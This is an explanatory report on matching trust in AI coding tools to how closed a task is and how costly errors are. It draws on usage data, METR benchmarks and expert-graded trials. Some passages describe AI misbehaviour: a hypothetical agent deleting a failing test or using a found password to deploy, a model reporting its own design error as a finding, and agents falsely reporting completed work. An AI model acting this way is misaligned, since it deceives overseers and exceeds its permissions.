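# How the type of software task and the cost of errors should set trust in AI coding tools

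## What does it mean to trust an AI with a software task?

AI coding tools are programs that use a large language model (a system trained on very large amounts of text and code) to write, change and explain software. Early tools finished the line a programmer was typing or wrote a short function from a one-sentence description. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (De La Cruz, 2026) describes a second wave of tools, called agents, that plan a change, search the existing code, edit several files, run the tests, fix whatever fails and try again. An AI coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits code, runs commands and reacts to the results, with or without a person's approval at each step.

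Anyone who gives a task to an AI coding tool has to decide how much of the result to accept without checking it. That decision should depend heavily on how clearly someone can say what a correct result would be and how much harm a wrong one would do. People often treat these as a single factor, and much of the common advice about AI and software is wrong as a result.

### What the tools do and who uses them

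The most detailed public record of ordinary use is *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), published by Anthropic, the company behind the coding agent Claude Code. The study used a model to classify about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Writing, fixing and testing code made up 56% of the sessions. Another 17% were for operating software (deploying, configuring or monitoring it), 14% were for planning a change or working out how an existing system behaves, and the rest were for data analysis and prose. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change, leaving most of those to the agent.

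Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, but the longest stretches, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. These figures probably understate how long agents now run alone, because they are almost a year old and leave out sessions with no person at the keyboard, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity.

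The capability figures are much larger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes in half its attempts. METR estimated nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the model that Anthropic used as its comparison in February 2026. Newer models have probably exceeded that. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's original plot showed the length doubling every four months, and that its November update found some capabilities still improving exponentially, though models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding. As Anthropic pointed out, the hours measure how long the task would take a person, not how long the model runs. Because a model fails half its attempts at tasks of that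 length, the figure is a poor guide to what work anyone should accept without reading it.

AI tools are widely used, at least among programmers who answer surveys. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked about them every year since 2023. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) gives the share of developers using AI tools as 44% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*, which drew 30,903 responses, 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. Agents came later and spread faster. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% of 1,100 people polled in April 2026 used them at work, compared with 31% in the previous year's survey. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that respondents choose to take part and tend to be Stack Overflow regulars,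 and that the company changed the wording of its usage question in 2026. Use has almost certainly grown, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

### A working vocabulary

Consider a firm that makes hospital infusion pumps, the bedside machines that push a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. A nurse enters a dose in micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. The pump's motor works in millilitres per hour. Somewhere in the pump a small function converts one into the other:

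rate (mL/h) = dose (µg/kg/min) × weight (kg) × 60 ÷ concentration (µg/mL)

For a dose of 5, a patient of 70 kg and a drug at 1,600 micrograms per millilitre, the rate comes to 13.1 mL/h.

That formula, together with rules for rounding and for impossible inputs, is the function's *specification*, the statement of what the software must do. A *test* runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, here 13.1. The expected result comes from an *oracle*, which is software researchers' term for any means of deciding whether a program's output is correct, such as a test, a proof checker or a pharmacist with a calculator. In *code review*, a second engineer reads the change before it joins the product. *Deployment* puts the software into use, here by loading it onto pumps in hospital wards. A mistake found before deployment takes the firm some time to fix, but after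 deployment it can affect a patient.

An AI's *autonomy* is separate from the *level of trust* placed in it. Autonomy is how much the AI may decide and do without a person's approval, and the level of trust is how far someone relies on its output without further checking. A programmer who accepts a suggested line without reading it gives the tool almost no autonomy but trusts it completely. A team that lets an agent work all night on an isolated copy of the code, then reads every change in the morning, gives it a lot of autonomy but very little trust.

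That distinction helps explain usage data. Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, but they can switch this off. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. If so, experienced users have granted more autonomy without giving up oversight, and a rising auto-approval rate is only weak evidence of rising trust. In the April poll, Stack Overflow found that 63% of respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot.

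### Two questions, four cells

A *closed-domain task* has fully stated requirements, comes with the context needed to do it, and produces a result that someone can check against a clear criterion. In an *open-ended task*, part of the work is deciding what the right result is, usually under constraints that nobody has written down. Real jobs fall at many points between these two.

The other question is the *impact of an error*, meaning how much harm a mistake would do if it got into software in use, including how far it would spread and whether anyone could undo it. Combining the two questions gives a grid of four cells, and the pump maker has work in all of them.

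| | An error is cheap | An error is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Closed** | A one-off script that sorts log files | The function that converts dose units |
| **Open-ended** | A throwaway prototype of a dashboard | The pump's alarm and shutdown design |

The log script is the easy case. An engineer wants last month's files in date order, can see at a glance whether the order is right, and will delete the script the same day.

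The dose converter is just as closed. It fits in a few lines, and a pharmacist could write out a hundred correct answers in an afternoon. But suppose the code reads a weight in pounds as if it were kilograms. It then treats the 70 kg patient, who weighs 154 pounds, as weighing 154 kg, and the pump runs at 28.9 mL/h instead of 13.1. The program doesn't crash, and the number on the display looks normal. The patient receives more than twice the intended dose, as does every other patient whose weight is given in pounds.

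The dashboard has no specification to violate, because nobody knows yet what it should do. A product manager wants to see what a ward-level view of forty pumps might look like, and will work out what is needed by rejecting early versions. If the prototype shows made-up data and never leaves the manager's laptop, a bad version wastes a few minutes.

Alarm and shutdown design is also open-ended, and here a wrong choice can harm the patient. If the pump stops when its sensor reports air in the line, it protects the patient from the air but also cuts off the drug, which may be the greater danger for someone whose blood pressure depends on it. It is also hard to decide how often an alarm should repeat in a ward where nurses hear alarms all day and have begun to ignore them. The right choices depend on the drug, the ward, the staff and the other equipment at the bedside, so no pharmacist can write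 them out in an afternoon.

### The rule of thumb and where it fails

The usual advice is to trust AI with bounded coding tasks but not with systems, which matches what most programmers do. According to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), developers who use AI apply it mainly to generating code in areas they know (67%) and to debugging (61%), and far less to deploying, operating or troubleshooting live systems (20%). *Beyond Code* (Burns, Elbaum and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop of computing researchers, similarly found that developers mostly use AI to generate local code under human supervision, rely on it little for planning or deployment, and don't trust it enough for safety-critical work.

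The rule gives sensible answers for the log script and the alarm design, but a dangerous one for the dose converter. The converter is clearly bounded coding, so a firm that followed the rule literally would trust an AI to write it. For the dashboard, the rule is too strict, because it would keep an AI off a job where mistakes do very little harm. The rule therefore works only for closed tasks where errors do little harm and open-ended tasks where errors are dangerous, which are two of the four combinations.

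The assumption that larger steps are riskier presumably persists because size and risk do tend to go together. A decision about a whole system affects more parts than a decision inside one function, so a bad one can do more widespread damage. But the link is loose. Anthropic had Claude score nearly a million individual agent actions for risk, on a scale from 1 to 10, and averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Fetching and displaying patients' medical records was among the riskiest groups, at 4.4, although looking up a record is a very limited action. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading scored 2.2. The scores are a model's estimates, and some of the actions may have been simulations, so the exact values mean little. Still, the size of a step was evidently a poor guide to its risk.

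Careful writers also conflate the two questions. De La Cruz proposes more automation for "routine, well-specified changes" and closer supervision for a group that includes ambiguous requirements and safety-critical systems. The dose converter is well specified and safety-critical, so it falls into both categories.

In its latest survey, Stack Overflow asked how far people trust AI output at work and offered separate answers for ease of checking and for low risk. Of the respondents, 48% chose "I trust it when I can easily verify the output" and 16% chose low-risk tasks only. The accompanying text misreports the first figure as the share who trust AI only for tasks that are low-risk and easy to verify. At the pump maker, trusting AI with whatever is easy to verify would let it write the dose converter but not the dashboard, while trusting it only with low-risk work would let it write the dashboard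 but not the dose converter.

Other advice starts from the consequences of errors instead. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, is about building software by prompting a model and never looking at the code. It recommends this for disposable software whose few users understand and accept the risks, and warns against it for code that is complex, widely used or consequential. That is good advice for the dashboard, and following it would stop the firm from shipping a dose converter whose code nobody had read, but it offers less help with what to do next. Checking the converter against a hundred answers from a pharmacist can do a great deal to establish that it is right, whoever or whatever wrote it, but no comparable check exists for the alarms. Knowing how dangerous an error would be helps the firm decide how much assurance it needs, but whether it can get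 that assurance easily depends on how closed the task is.

### Competence and conduct

So far, "trust" has meant trust in an AI's *competence*, or whether it will make mistakes. When an agent can run commands, trust also involves its *conduct*, specifically whether it will stay within its instructions.

Suppose the firm tells an agent to fix a rounding fault in the dose converter. If the new code still rounds wrongly, that is a failure of competence. The firm also has a serious problem if the code rounds correctly but the agent deleted a test that kept failing, or used a colleague's password it found in a configuration file to load the new version onto a hospital's pumps.

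A closed task offers much less protection here. The pharmacist's hundred answers can show that the function computes the right rates, but not what else the agent accessed or changed while writing it, so the firm also needs logs of the agent's actions and limits on its access. In Stack Overflow's April poll, 60% of respondents said they already block agents from making unapproved changes to systems.

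There is some evidence on a milder aspect of conduct, whether an agent stops to ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code paused for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it paused more often than humans interrupted it. Of its pauses, 12% were to request missing credentials or access and 11% were to request approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. Counting pauses also doesn't show how often the agent should have asked but carried on, which is what a pump maker would worry about.

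An agent's conduct can also move a job from one column of the grid to the other. Errors in the log script do little harm if the agent works on a copy of the files. But if the same agent, with the same specification, has permission to delete files on the server that holds the only record of what each pump delivered, a careless clean-up could destroy the evidence a hospital needs after an overdose. The firm has to consider the worst the agent could do with the access it has, which may be far worse than anything a faulty sorting script could do.

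## What makes a software task closed or open-ended?

The distinction between closed and open-ended tasks is much older than AI coding tools. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote of "well structured" and "ill structured" problems in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973). Simon thought a formal definition was impossible and instead listed six features of well structured problems. The more of them a problem has, the better structured it is.

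The first feature is a definite criterion for judging any proposed solution and a mechanical way of applying it. The next three require that the solver can describe every state it might reach or consider, every move between states, and everything it might learn along the way. If the solution involves acting on the physical world, the solver's model must also predict the effects of each action with complete accuracy. Finally, the basic steps must require only a practical amount of computing and searching.

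Designing a house meets almost none of the criteria for a closed task. An architect has no test that shows a design is right, and nobody could list in advance all the shapes and materials that might come up (Simon's own attempt at a list includes ice and camel's hides). The finished building also behaves in ways the drawings didn't predict, as with Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs, which often leaked.

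Simon was willing to call the choice of a single chess move well structured, but not a whole game. Chess has exact rules and a best move in every position, but a player can't calculate that move in practice and has to rely on estimates of how good each position is. The opponent's replies also keep changing the problem.

Simon concluded that the boundary is vague and depends partly on the solver's knowledge and computing power. He also argued that computers could tackle ill structured problems with the kinds of methods they already had, so an AI may still do an open-ended task well. Chess programs now beat the best human players, though they still work from estimates. The first of the six features, a criterion for judging solutions, matters most to someone deciding how far to trust an AI's output, because without it a good result is hard to tell from a bad one.

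### Software that changes its surroundings

In 1980, Meir Lehman, a computer scientist who had studied the growth of IBM's operating systems across releases, classified programs by their relation to the world. Adrian Colyer's 2020 summary of Lehman's *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* describes three types. A formal specification completely defines what an S-program must do, so the programmer only has to solve the problem as stated. A P-program solves a real problem using an approximate description of it. For example, software that plans van deliveries might assume an average speed for each road. If the vans keep arriving late, someone has to change the program even though the problem is the same. An E-program automates a human or social activity and becomes part of the world it describes. The delivery planner becomes an E-program if enough drivers follow its advice to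 change the traffic it is supposed to predict.

P-programs are hard to keep apart from the other types. Lehman and Ramil (2001), in *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management*, dropped the category because the S and E types could mostly cover it. That leaves S-programs, which people judge by their specification, and E-programs, which people judge by their results. Lehman pointed out that an E-program can be formally correct but useless, or can break its specification and still satisfy its users. An E-program also never stays finished. *Software Evolution* (Lehman and Ramil, 2003) describes how building, installing and using a system changes both the activity it supports and the surroundings it works in, so that the system needs changing again.

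Kang and Shaw (2024), in *tl;dr*, draw a similar distinction between jobs. They use "programmer" for someone who mainly writes code to meet goals set by someone else, and "software engineer" for someone responsible for the design, structure and qualities of a whole system. This matches the division between closed and open-ended tasks only roughly, because a programmer may receive a vague request and an engineer may have to answer a checkable question, such as whether a server can handle a thousand requests a second.

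Kang and Shaw also use software researcher Michael Jackson's distinction between the machine and the world. Requirements usually concern the world, but software directly controls only the machine. A hospital might require that a nurse finds out within thirty seconds when an infusion pump has stopped. The pump's software can sound the speaker, but meeting the requirement also depends on assumptions, such as a nurse being within earshot and able to tell this alarm from the one at the next bed. Tests of the code can't establish either assumption. Verification checks whether software meets its specification, but Kang and Shaw point out that it can't show whether the specification captures what the client wanted. That requires validation, which relies on knowledge that people often haven't written down. Clients often struggle to say what they want from a product until they have used it.

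### A grid for AI assistants

Pete Hodgson, a software consultant, applied similar ideas to AI tools in *Why Your AI Coding Assistant Keeps Doing It Wrong* (2025). His "Constraint-Context matrix" has two axes. One runs from a constrained solution space, with one obvious answer, to an open one, with many legitimate answers. The other is context, meaning whether the tool has the background knowledge it needs or would have to guess at it.

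Hodgson's example of a constrained task is removing a feature flag, a switch in the code that turns a feature on or off. When a team no longer needs the switch, someone deletes it along with the old code that depended on it. By contrast, a request to let users upload several photos at once leaves much undecided, including what the screen should look like, what happens if some uploads fail, and whether to limit file sizes.

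Hodgson compared the context that agents had in May 2025 to that of a new hire who has read all the onboarding material and is good at searching the code, but doesn't know which libraries the team prefers or that a shared tool for the job already exists. Agents have improved since then and can infer many conventions from existing code, but they still can't infer a decision that left no trace in anything they can read.

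The matrix leaves out how hard it is to check the result. Suppose a team asks for a change that prevents a deadlock, where two parts of a program block each other forever. The goal is clear, and the agent may have all the relevant code. But the deadlock may depend on timing that occurs in only one of a million test runs, so a wrong fix could easily look right.

### Four tests of closedness

Together, these accounts give four tests of how closed a task is. The first is whether the requirements are complete. They are incomplete if two competent people could read the same request and disagree about whether a result is acceptable. Complete requirements don't have to dictate the solution, so a task can be closed even when there are many good ways to do it. Lehman and Ramil treat anything a specification omits as a "don't care", which is harmless as long as the client really doesn't care.

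The next condition for a closed task is a reliable oracle, meaning a check that rarely accepts a wrong result. This is Simon's criterion, together with a mechanical process for applying it. A task can have complete requirements and still lack such an oracle, as the timing fault and the best move in chess both show.

The third test is whether the context is contained, meaning that everything relevant is in the instructions, code and documents that the AI can consult. This depends partly on the tool, since an agent that can search a whole codebase needs less help than one that can read only one file.

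The last factor is whether the world around the software is stable. Software that is correct at release may not stay correct if that world changes, and Lehman's E-programs help cause such changes.

Most tasks pass some of these tests only partly. The remedy depends on which ones a task fails. If the agent lacks context, pointing it to the right file may be enough, but if the software's surroundings are unstable, someone has to keep watching the software after release.

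Writing a checksum function for an infusion pump is a very closed task. The pump stores a file of drugs and dose limits, and the function helps detect damage to that file. A simple version adds up all the bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 256. The bytes 200, 100 and 50 add up to 350, which leaves a remainder of 94. If damage changes the 100 to 101, the remainder becomes 95, and the mismatch reveals the damage.

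The requirements fit in a sentence or two, including what to return for an empty file. For an oracle, an engineer can work out the right answer in a spreadsheet, or compare the function with a separately written one on thousands of random files. The function needs no context beyond the bytes, and the rules of addition won't change, so it passes all four tests. However, if the 200 and the 100 swap places, the total is still 350 and the checksum is still 94, so even a correct function would miss that kind of damage. More thorough testing of the function won't show whether a plain sum protects a drug file well enough, which is a separate and more open question.

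The photo upload fails the requirements test for the reasons Hodgson gave. It has an oracle for only part of the job. An automated test can confirm that all ten photos sent were stored, but the team has to watch people use the screen to find out whether it confuses them. Some of the context is in the existing upload code, and some, such as how much the company is willing to spend on storage, may not be written down anywhere. The surroundings are only fairly stable, because phones adopt new image formats and users who find uploading easy may send far more photos than the team planned for.

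The pump's alarm design does badly on all four tests. The requirements are incomplete because experts may disagree about how often an alarm should repeat, or whether a small air bubble should stop the drug. A trial in a simulated ward would give some evidence about whether a design works, but it is slow, covers few situations and relies on nurses who know they are being watched. Much of the context lies in the habits of a particular ward. The surroundings are unstable, partly because the alarm can change how nurses behave. If it sounds for every tiny bubble, they may learn to ignore it, so a rule that detects more problems can lead nurses to catch fewer of them.

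### Closed tasks can be enormous

A task's size doesn't determine whether it is closed or open-ended. The delay before the pump's alarm repeats may be a single value in the code, which an agent could change in moments, but choosing that value is an open-ended task. Some closed tasks have taken months of work and vast amounts of computing.

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number, which means finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give it. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a challenge. According to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, researchers factored the 250-digit RSA-250 in 2020, reportedly using tens of thousands of computers over several months.

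Two larger numbers on the list were factored in September 2026. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, reported on 3 September that Eric Lu had announced the factors of the 260-digit RSA-260. Scientific American wrote that Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, had apparently used no AI. But kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, on the Czech technology site Root.cz, credits AI agents and graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. On 19 September, Stephen Weis factored the 270-digit RSA-896 with Anthropic's Claude. According to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to run on GPUs. The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the equivalent of one GPU running for 30 years.

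Checking the result is trivial by comparison. Weis (2026) published both 135-digit factors in *RSA-896*, and any computer can multiply them almost instantly, so nobody has to trust Weis, Claude or the chips to accept the answer. A reader can even check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391.

The multiplication checks only the answer, though, not whether the adapted software would work on other numbers or whether another programmer could maintain it. Producing factoring software for other people to rely on would have been a much less closed task.

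A task can be easy to check even if no one can do it. The factors of RSA-2048, a number of the size commonly used for encryption, would be simple to verify. But *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks attacks on RSA, estimates that factoring RSA-2048 with the best conventional method would be about 35 billion times as hard as factoring RSA-896.

### How to make an open task more closed

People can often make a task more closed before giving it to an AI. Hodgson recommends more specific directions, smaller sub-tasks and more context. For example, a programmer might ask an agent for a plan to store first and last names in separate database columns. A better request would add that the plan must carry over the existing data, keep every change compatible with the previous version and keep the service online. Each requirement settles something the agent would otherwise have to guess.

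In a passage that Colyer quotes, Lehman asserted that developers can always keep dividing a P- or E-program until every module can be an S-program. Lehman and Ramil, who call such modules the bricks of larger systems, recommend giving individual developers precisely specified assignments of this kind, because developers otherwise build in assumptions that nobody records or notices.

For the photo upload, a product manager might decide that users can send only JPEGs, up to twenty at a time and ten megabytes each. If one photo fails, the rest still go through and the user sees a list of the failures. The team can then ask for a function that takes a list of files and returns the ones that break a rule. That piece is almost as closed as the checksum. The agent can model the remaining pieces on the team's existing code for uploading single photos.

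This is possible only because the manager did the open-ended part of the job. That fits Anthropic's finding that people made most of the planning decisions in Claude Code sessions themselves. An agent can do some of the planning too, by listing the questions a request leaves open or proposing the file limits. But if the same agent writes the rules, the code and the tests, passing every test shows only that its work is consistent, so someone who knows the users still has to decide whether the rules are good.

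Supplying context also depends on the state of the code. Jackson and Meng (2026), in *challenges of AI-based software development*, argue that a model should receive exactly the context each sub-task needs, and that this requires modular code, in which each function of the software has its own place. They also cite an experiment by Orlanski and colleagues in which the code's functions became more uneven each time an AI extended it. Uneven functions are only an indirect sign of poor structure, but if the pattern holds in ordinary projects, an agent's own changes will gradually make later tasks harder to isolate. That would be consistent with Lehman's law that a system's complexity increases as it evolves unless someone works to reduce it.

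### When correct parts make a wrong whole

Even if Lehman was right that any system can be divided into S-programs, choosing the division is also an open-ended task. Simon noted that some ways of dividing a design do less damage than others to the connections between its parts. The order of work matters too, since an architect who starts with the façade will end up with a different house from one who starts with the rooms.

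Simon also saw that people working on one part tend to neglect its effects on the others, that a later decision can undo an earlier one without anyone noticing, and that some requirements never come to mind. He quotes a 1920s account of how the British navy designed battleships, in which specialists in guns, engines, torpedoes and wireless each had a fairly well-defined job. Once the drawings came together, the specialists' requirements turned out to conflict, and the departments had to negotiate compromises. About fourteen departments had a say in the final details.

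The number of possible conflicts rises quickly as a system grows. Lehman and Ramil observe that the potential connections between a system's elements grow with the square of their number. Five modules make 10 pairs, and twenty make 190. Good design prevents most pairs from affecting each other, but someone still has to find out which ones do.

Suppose the pump maker splits part of its alarm software into two closed tasks. One module stops the motor and requests an alarm whenever the sensor detects air in the line. The other reduces noise on the ward by holding back further alarms for two minutes after a nurse silences any alarm. An agent writes both modules, and both pass all their tests. Then a nurse silences a low-battery warning, and ten seconds later air enters the line. The motor stops and the alarm stays silent, as the specifications require. The patient receives no drug for almost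 two minutes before the alarm sounds.

The design lacks a rule that silencing one alarm must never hold back a warning that the pump has stopped. The rule is easy to implement and test once someone has written it down, but neither module's specification includes it, and an agent that sees only one specification has little reason to think of it. An agent that sees both may well spot the conflict, so the firm should ask one to look. If the agent finds nothing, the firm still can't be sure the design is safe, because it has no complete list of rules for the whole pump.

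## How much better is AI at closed tasks than at open-ended ones?

AI agents now match or beat skilled programmers on many coding tasks that a computer can score. But when experts have to judge the work, even the best models usually produce something the experts would not accept. No single number describes the gap, because studies have used different models and standards, and its size depends heavily on what counts as finished.

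### When the tests pass and the maintainers refuse

The most direct evidence comes from judging the same work in two ways. METR's *Research Update*, from August 2025, describes an experiment in which an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real requests from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each request, and 1.3 hours on average. METR scored the results with tests that the developers had written and the agent had not seen. The agent passed 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points.

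METR then read 15 of the changes and found that the project could accept none of them as they stood. Four had passed every test, but METR estimated that even those needed 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole job. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three broke the project's formatting or typing rules, and one implemented the core function incorrectly.

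The sample was very small, the model dated from early 2025, and METR's own staff did the grading. Both projects have stricter standards than most. The kinds of faults are still informative. The requests were clear, and one asked for a function that extracts part of a string without splitting an emoji. Writing that function was a closed task, but producing a change that the project would accept was less so. Even then, most of the faults had little to do with deep judgement, since a program can check formatting and an agent can infer a project's documentation rules from its existing files.

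METR ran a larger comparison in March 2026, this time with maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The changes were attempts at problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of reported faults from real projects that scores each fix with automated tests. Five models wrote them, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

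The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes approved would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. They would have refused roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the refused changes had only stylistic problems, but others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the reported fault.

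Maintainers accepted only 68% of the fixes that their own projects had once accepted, so competent people disagree about what is acceptable. The requirements are also incomplete in a way that no test suite reveals.

METR warns against treating the 24-point gap as a limit on what the agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human developer would revise after reading the reviewer's comments. The maintainers also worked without their projects' usual automated checks, although METR helped the agents by telling reviewers to ignore missing tests. Maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but that difference could be due to chance. It fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that led the field on release. The study therefore doesn't show whether the gap is growing or shrinking.

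### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time, are based almost entirely on closed tasks. METR measures a task's length by paying programmers to complete it and recording how long they take. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that these tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Workplace tasks often depend on other people and have goals that may change along the way.

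*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025 and was doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

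The exact length is uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, METR's estimate was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR's task set contained few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long those would take a person.

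The rate of improvement is better established. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human times. A consistent error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, but this possible bias remains untested.

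### What a 50% success rate leaves out

A 27-hour horizon might mean that the model has a 50% chance of completing each task of that length, or that it always completes half of them and never completes the rest. The horizon alone isn't enough to tell which is true. In the first case, a failed task is worth retrying, and in the second, a team could learn which kinds of work to keep away from the model.

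It also can't show how short a task must be for the model to succeed 99% or 99.9% of the time, because that depends on how failures arise. One simple assumption is that every hour of work carries the same risk, which makes the chance of success on a task of *t* hours

P = 0.5^(t/27)

METR instead fits an S-shaped curve to the logarithm of task length, and the curve's steepness varies between models. If, for illustration, a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, the two assumptions give very different results for the same 27-hour model.

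| Required success rate | Same risk in every hour | S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes | 32 seconds |

The bottom two rows are extrapolations, and probably poor ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks that take a person two minutes and tasks that take thirty, so shortening a task within that range does little to make success more likely. A few hundred tasks are also far too few to measure a failure rate of one in a thousand, since failure on a single badly worded task would push the measured rate well above that.

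In *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* (2026), Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, argues that people underestimate the work still needed to make coding agents reliable. Moving from 90% to 99% reliability means removing nine out of every ten remaining failures. Gorman contends that this is as hard as reaching 90% was, and that going from 99% to 99.9% is as hard again. He bases this argument on experience with high-integrity software, not on measurements of agents.

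The S-shaped curve gives a similar answer. With the steepness assumed above, raising the success rate on tasks of a fixed length from 50% to 90% takes about four doublings of the horizon, as does going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%. At 3.6 months per doubling, each extra nine would take a little over a year. If so, Gorman is right about the effort, but "wall" is the wrong word, because models could keep adding nines at a steady pace. This assumes that the trend continues and the curve keeps its shape, and neither is certain.

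Gorman also describes how errors build up over a long job. Let C be the chance that the model makes no error in a step, and P the chance that something catches an error before it spreads. The chance that a step leaves no error behind is then

R = C + (1 − C) × P

Suppose the model gets 98% of steps right and the checks catch half of its errors. R is then 0.99, and the chance of completing 100 steps without an uncaught error is only 37%. If the checks catch 95% of errors, R rises to 0.999 and the chance rises to 90%, even though the model is the same. This calculation underestimates the chance of success for agents that go back and repair earlier mistakes, but it suggests why the kind of task matters so much. In a closed task, an agent can check its work after every step, while a bad early decision in an open-ended task may go unnoticed for days.

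### Work that takes an expert to grade

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI could do its employees' jobs. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the grading criteria on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). But Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it.

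The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgement or learning a style from examples. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about those models. Testing the code would probably not have exposed the mistake, because the fault was in the experiment's design and in GPT-6 Astra's conclusion.

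Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the standard of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to be cautious about having a model grade itself. These results come from one small employer, and a research group's tasks may not resemble those of a software firm.

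Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents a much longer job. They gave the agents the central questions of two research papers, unpublished so that no agent could look up the answers, and asked the papers' original authors to grade the agents' work. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing credit and full web access.

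The agents handled the engineering well. They debugged failing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers had to step in for only one technical fault, a bug in the software that ran the agents. Before the experiment, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The research was poor. On a scale from 1 to 6, the original authors scored one paper 2 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had begun with ideas much like the authors' own, but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their budget unused. AI reviewers repeatedly criticised the drafts, but the agents mostly added caveats to their claims and did not rethink the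 work.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software produced nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model or software alone probably doesn't explain them. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, a clearly closed requirement, which complicates the division between engineering and judgement. In a long job, agents can lose track of simple rules as well as misjudge difficult questions.

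An agent's report of success is also unreliable. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a count of 849 failed runs by ten models in Claude Code, 641 of which ended with a message saying the work was complete.

METR has also started to test models' judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found progress on tasks that are hard to score.

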